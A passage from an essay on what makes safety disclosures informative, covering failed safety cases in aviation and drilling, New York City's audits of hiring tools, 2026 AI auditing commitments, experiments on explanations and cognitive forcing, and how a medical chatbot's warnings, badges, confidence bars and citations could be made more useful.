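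The Boeing 787's batteries are the simplest example. The manufacturer scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the cells and rejected fewer than 1% of them. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show such defects, so passing the scan was almost no evidence that a battery was sound. In its safety assessment, Boeing had estimated the chance of a battery venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but two such incidents occurred within the first 52,000.

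On Deepwater Horizon, the crew explained away the result of a test that could detect the problem. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to see whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. The pressure rose again, which meant that the cement was leaking. The crew decided that something squeezing the pipe had caused the rise, repeated the test on a different line, and accepted the good result there even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

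Before the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a report on another mission gave a 99% probability that one area of the fuel tank would shed no foam. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights with no foam loss. On Columbia's last flight, foam from that area struck the shuttle's wing and fatally damaged it. Investigators later put the chance of foam loss from that area at about 10%.

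In practice, Rae and Alexander identify probative blindness partly by checking that an activity left an organisation's beliefs about safety unchanged. That criterion is too broad on its own, because a good test of a safe system should also leave people believing that it is safe. The battery scan was worthless because it would have had the same result if the batteries had been dangerous. The researchers point out that regulators tend to assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger, but somebody needs to check that assumption.

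The four cases can't show how common the problem is, because Rae and Alexander chose cases that had gone wrong and in which mistaken beliefs had played a part. Hindsight also makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. But an auditor can check whether a test would reveal an unsafe system before any accident happens. For example, she can scan a known defect and see whether the scanner detects it.

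### The case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but improve them. In the 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" when used properly, because they provide a structure for anticipating risks. His review recommended that the military write its own, keep them short and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also proposed calling them "Risk Cases", because a team that sets out to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to conclude that it is.

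Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, defend safety cases more cautiously. All three study safety cases for a living, and Alexander is one of the two researchers who described probative blindness. They admit that the evidence for the benefits of safety cases is poor and consists mainly of interviews and accounts of individual projects. But they say this doesn't show that safety cases fail, because most other safety activities lack good evidence too. They think the question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed rules for each industry, and in which circumstances.

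A set of rules can degenerate into box-ticking just as a safety case can, and nobody knows how many accidents good safety cases have prevented. These are fair objections to abandoning safety cases because of the Nimrod, but weak reasons to introduce them somewhere new, since a safety case takes money and skilled people away from other safety work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this and think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect, so a bad one probably does harm.

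Most of the benefit of a safety case may come from writing it. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases could work by making engineers understand their own system better, in which case automating the task would defeat its purpose. Hiring outsiders could defeat it too. Haddon-Cave complained that the consultants who wrote military safety cases had little practical knowledge of operating or maintaining the equipment, and might never have examined it. But insiders have more reason to reach a favourable conclusion. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whom Haddon-Cave cites at length, says that a safety case needs someone skilled at attacking it as well as someone skilled at writing it, and that organisations often neglect the first. An outside auditor who reads the reports could fill that role.

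### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of certain AI systems since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favours people of each sex and each racial and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8.

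The law requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as the employer publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The summary gives applicants and regulators a number they can act on, which a badge would not, but it doesn't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

Very few employers posted an audit report. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that an automated hiring tool was in use.

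The other 373 employers may have been complying with the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit could mean that an employer had no such tool, considered its tool exempt, or was ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell compliance from violation. The economists' argument that buyers will read silence as a bad sign fails here, because silence can have innocent explanations. An employer with an embarrassing ratio also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

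The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. These were not proven violations, but the gap suggests that the department had not checked thoroughly. It depended largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it.

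With a public list of every employer that uses such a tool, including those that claim an exemption, anyone could compare it with the posted audit summaries and see which of these employers have not posted one.

### What AI companies have promised since

Several commitments from 2026 would extend outside checks to the most advanced AI systems. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The public could find out whether a company had appointed an auditor, and a company that hadn't would plainly have failed to meet its commitment. But a company can have the controls,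 auditor and committee even if its system is unsafe and the auditor's findings stay private. To make the audits informative, the companies would have to publish the findings and say in advance which ones would stop a release.

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators might get the deep access that METR lacked when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but access alone doesn't give the public any evidence. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish, as METR did, can't easily report that the company has failed. The pledge would be much more useful if evaluators could publish their conclusions without permission, with only genuine security secrets removed.

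Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty stops companies from declining an audit, but it can still produce very little evidence if companies decide whether it applies to them, as happened in New York. The standard auditors apply will matter just as much. If they check only whether a developer followed its own safety plan, a developer with a vague plan will pass more easily than one that promised more. Outsiders could spot this from a published summary that listed the plan's commitments and gave the evidence for each, but not from a statement that the developer had complied.

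OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training, which would require a developer to argue that a system is safe while it is still learning. That makes sense for models that can use tools, because they can do damage before release. The stated use would then be a particular training run with set limits, such as no internet access. If the model got online, the claim would clearly be false, and the developer could commit in advance to stopping the run if that happened.

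The public could learn something from such a safety case without seeing every technical detail. A short list of the hazards that the developer had not yet resolved, with the name of whoever accepted each one, would be hard to mistake for reassurance, and for the Nimrod it would have included the fire hazard.

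## What makes a disclosure informative, and how to test one

A list of unresolved hazards is informative because it would be shorter if the system were safer. An audit badge may look the same either way. Five questions help to separate informative disclosures from merely reassuring ones:

1. Could it have come out differently?
2. Does it differ between right and wrong answers, or between good and bad systems?
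3. Can its audience check it for less than the stake is worth?
4. Does someone pay if it is false?
5. Can readers see what the developer left out?

Anyone can check, without collecting data, whether a disclosure could have come out differently. The test is to imagine the system at its worst and consider whether the words on the screen would change. The warning "can make mistakes" would stay the same, and the Boeing 787's batteries would still have passed their scan.

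An informative disclosure varies with whether the answer is right, whereas a confidence figure picked at random varies regardless. TRUSTe refused its seal to some websites, yet untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have it. To test a disclosure, somebody competent has to mark a sample of answers right or wrong and count how often the disclosure appears with the right answers and with the wrong ones.

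A disclosure that appears with every answer can still help if people can check it. Checking is worthwhile when the time it takes is worth less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check would reveal the error, times the harm avoided. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch half of such errors, and acting on a wrong answer would cost $200. The check is then worth $10, or half an hour to someone who values her time at $20 an hour. If she can't understand the evidence, she has almost no chance of catching an error, and the check may not be worth even a minute.

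When people can't check a claim, it is more informative if whoever makes it would lose something by being wrong, such as money, a licence or a named expert's reputation. That risk makes it harder for bad developers to make the same claim. But a penalty does little to deter false claims that are unlikely to be discovered.

A developer can mislead readers with a true statement by leaving out relevant facts. "Passed nine safety tests" is true of a system that took nine tests and of one that took 20 and failed 11. Readers can't tell which is the case unless the developer also publishes the total number of tests.

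A disclosure can be informative without doing well on all five questions. It helps people judge an answer if it differs between right and wrong answers, or if they can check the disclosure. The other questions are most useful to someone who can't check the disclosure and has no data on whether it differs between right and wrong answers.

### Making answers cheap to check

The best evidence on the effort of checking comes from a study that used mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people, most of whom had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

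The drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the route. This fits how much work the route saves, since a small maze takes little longer to solve than to check, while following a line through a large one is much easier than solving it. An exploratory analysis found that people's accuracy in the large mazes also rose, so they hadn't just become more suspicious.

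The format also mattered. When the team wrote out the same route as directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, as expected if they weigh the stake against the effort.

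People placed a higher value on routes that were easier to check. In a test of how much pay they would give up for an explanation, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for written directions, though 100 credits were worth only 10 cents.

In these experiments, the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A chatbot's explanation of bad diet advice may have no such flaw, so the results show what an ideal explanation can do.

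Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They list 29 results from published experiments and check whether people with an AI's help did better than either the people or the AI alone. The assisted people did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence gave the same benefit without an explanation.

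The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. The maze study is also one of the five successes, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Still, the rule explains why highlighted words in a review rarely help. They show what influenced the AI, but a reader has to judge the whole review to know whether the AI was right.

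Even a poor AI is useful when people can verify its answers. In an example from the paper, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let users recognise every correct answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time on her own can accept those answers and solve the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82%. If she only became more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, she would do much worse.

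Some answers are only partly checkable. If a route crosses a wall, people can see that it fails, but not whether another route reaches the exit. Fok and Weld also consider the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing only the route to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help, but showing the shortest route to each exit would, because people could compare them. They haven't tested this, and people would still have to trust that each route was the shortest. But the example illustrates how an accurate explanation can be useless because of what it omits.

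### Making people think before they accept

Checks do no good if people skip them. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people before they accept an answer, for example by having them make their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

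One design asked people to choose before seeing the AI's advice and then let them revise. Another showed the advice only if they clicked for it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds. The table compares these designs with ordinary explanations on the meals where the AI was wrong, and includes people who had no AI. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
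|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing undid a little less than half of the damage from the wrong advice. Accuracy across all the meals was about the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% with ordinary explanations. These averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. This loss offset much of the gain on meals where the AI was wrong.

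The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI and liked the system a little less, but neither difference was significant. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, they made a fully correct decision, including picking the best replacement, 11% of the time, up from 2%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

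Later experiments on forcing have had conflicting results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Prompting them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without increasing mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful, and combining the two prompts may have been no better than using one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

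Deciding first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams, answering each bonus question themselves before they saw answers from two AI systems. Teams with AI did better than the teams or the AI alone. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%. Every team answered first, so the tournament can't show whether answering first helped.

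### Linking each claim to its evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make research answers easier to check. The system breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the source papers. It also lists relevant claims from those papers that the answer omitted, which ordinary citations don't show.

The team recruited researchers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations. The results below come from 26 people. Trust and usability are average questionnaire scores. The last row shows how closely the edited text matched the AI's draft, where 1 means no edits.

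| | Source citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Similarity to the AI's draft | 0.73 | 0.75 |

People trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its drafts more. More than half mentioned time pressure, since the team had suggested about 20 minutes for each task and a new question took about 90 seconds to answer. The usability figures may be too favorable, because the team excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from using the system properly.

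Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure whether people found the drafts' errors, so the lower trust may or may not have been warranted. A small edit that corrected a serious mistake would barely have changed the similarity score. The list of omissions also has gaps. In tests on two other collections of scientific text, the software recovered 62% and 88% of the listed claims.

Little of this evidence comes from current language models. Nobody appears to have repeated the maze experiments with a real language model. Ghosh and colleagues extended forcing to generative AI, but they used different prompts and a different task from Buçinca's. PaperTrail ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trivia systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. Better models may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to detect, so these designs could become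 more or less effective.

### The swap test

A developer can test whether people respond to a disclosure's content by replacing the disclosure with one from another answer or another system. If trust and acceptance stay the same, people were probably responding to the presence of a disclosure. The study that gave people random citations was a partial version of this test, but nobody appears to have run the full test on a chatbot.

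To run the test, a researcher collects answers with their disclosures and has experts mark the answers right or wrong without seeing the disclosures. She then randomly assigns participants to see the same answers with no disclosure, with the original disclosure, or with a disclosure from another answer. The table shows what she might find if half the answers are right. The results for the original disclosures are taken from the earlier example, where A reassured people and B informed them.

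| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A, original | 75% | 65% | 0.29 |
| A, swapped | 75% | 65% | 0.29 |
| B, original | 75% | 35% | 1.06 |
| B, swapped | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |

Swapping the disclosures doesn't change the effect of A, because people never used its content. With B, half the right answers now carry a disclosure from a wrong answer, and half the wrong answers carry one from a right answer, so the benefit disappears.

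The swapped disclosure has to match the original in length, format and topic. Otherwise, people may notice that an explanation about enzymes doesn't belong under a question about migraine, which shows only that they read it. Another control is to swap disclosures between two right answers. If acceptance falls there too, people are reacting to the mismatch rather than to signs of an error.

To test an audit statement, the researcher would swap the statements of a system that passed and one that failed, then see which system people choose. In either version, participants shouldn't know about the swaps until afterwards, and nobody should receive swapped disclosures with advice they might act on.

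The main outcomes are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, from which the researcher can calculate d′ and c. Trust ratings, opened links and time spent help explain a change in those rates. She should also record what people do after rejecting an answer, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with one that is just as bad. To detect a ten-percentage-point change in an acceptance rate near 50%, she would need about 400 independent judgments of right answers and 400 of wrong answers in each group. She would need more judgments if each person judges several answers.

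A null result can mean either that the disclosure contains no information or that people ignore the information it contains. The researcher can tell which by calculating the likelihood ratio from the marked answers, which requires no participants. If the ratio is 1, the developer needs a better signal, but if it is well above 1, the problem is how the developer presents the signal.

A change in acceptance doesn't always mean that a disclosure is informative. Gor and colleagues found that the features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning, differed from those that won people's trust, such as quotations. Swapping the disclosure could therefore change acceptance greatly because people respond to quotations that are unrelated to accuracy. Only a higher d′ with the original disclosure shows that its content helped them.

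The test doesn't work on a warning that never varies, because swapping it changes nothing. For such a warning, a researcher can only compare people who see it with people who don't. She would also have to repeat either test after weeks of use, because first reactions may not last.

### Four disclosures on a medical chatbot

Suppose the patient with pancreatic cancer sees four disclosures beside the chatbot's bad advice about fat: a confidence bar at 85%, three citations, the warning "This assistant can make mistakes" and a badge that reads "Independently audited".

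| | Could it have come out differently? | Does it differ between right and wrong, or good and bad? | Can she check it cheaply? | Does someone pay if it is false? | Can she see what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | Yes, if it varies | Unknown without marked answers | No | No | No, she can't tell how often "85%" is right |
| Three citations | Their presence couldn't, but their content could | Only if wrong advice has less support | Partly, by reading three pages | Nobody answers for the match between page and advice | No, contrary sources don't appear |
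| Standing warning | No | No | It doesn't tell her whom to ask | No, she bears the harm | No, there is no error rate |
| Audit badge | Only if the auditor can refuse it | Unknown | No, there is no report | Not visibly | No, the scope, date and failures are missing |

The developer could make each of them more informative.

**The warning** should depend on the question. If testing shows that the chatbot makes more mistakes about diet in serious illness, the warning could appear only on answers to such questions and read "Diet advice for pancreatic cancer differs from advice for healthy people. Ask your dietitian before you cut out fat." This wouldn't show her which answers about pancreatic cancer are wrong, but it would tell her that this group of answers is riskier and direct her to someone who can find the mistake.

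The badge should be replaced with a short result, such as "In June 2026, cancer dietitians reviewed 500 answers from this version and judged 40 unsafe. The limit for approval was 50." The statement should name the auditor and link to the full report, including results for the systems that failed. She could then see that the audit covered questions like hers and that 8% of the answers were unsafe. A contract that made the developer pay for harm if the error rate exceeded a stated level would give it a reason to keep the claim accurate.

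**The confidence bar** should be based on how often the chatbot's past answers were right. Suppose dietitians check 200 answers about pancreatic disease that the chatbot had marked between 80% and 90%, and find that 124 are right. The bar should then show about 62% for such answers, with a note that the figure could be off by seven points. If answers with lower marks are right just as often, the developer should remove the bar for these questions, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. This could happen. In the trivia tournament, the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for deciding who was right when it disagreed with the players.

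**The citations** could help her most, but only if she can check them quickly. Reading three cited pages of 2,000 words each would take her about 25 minutes at 240 words a minute. The chatbot could quote the sentence it cites for each claim and state which disease and patients that sentence concerns. She might then notice that the sentence about avoiding fat comes from a page on a different illness.

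It should also show relevant guidance that contradicts the advice, as PaperTrail does with omitted claims, and state plainly when it finds no support. If Pancreatic Cancer UK's objection appeared directly under the advice, the patient could learn in a few seconds that specialists disagree with the chatbot, without knowing anything about enzymes.
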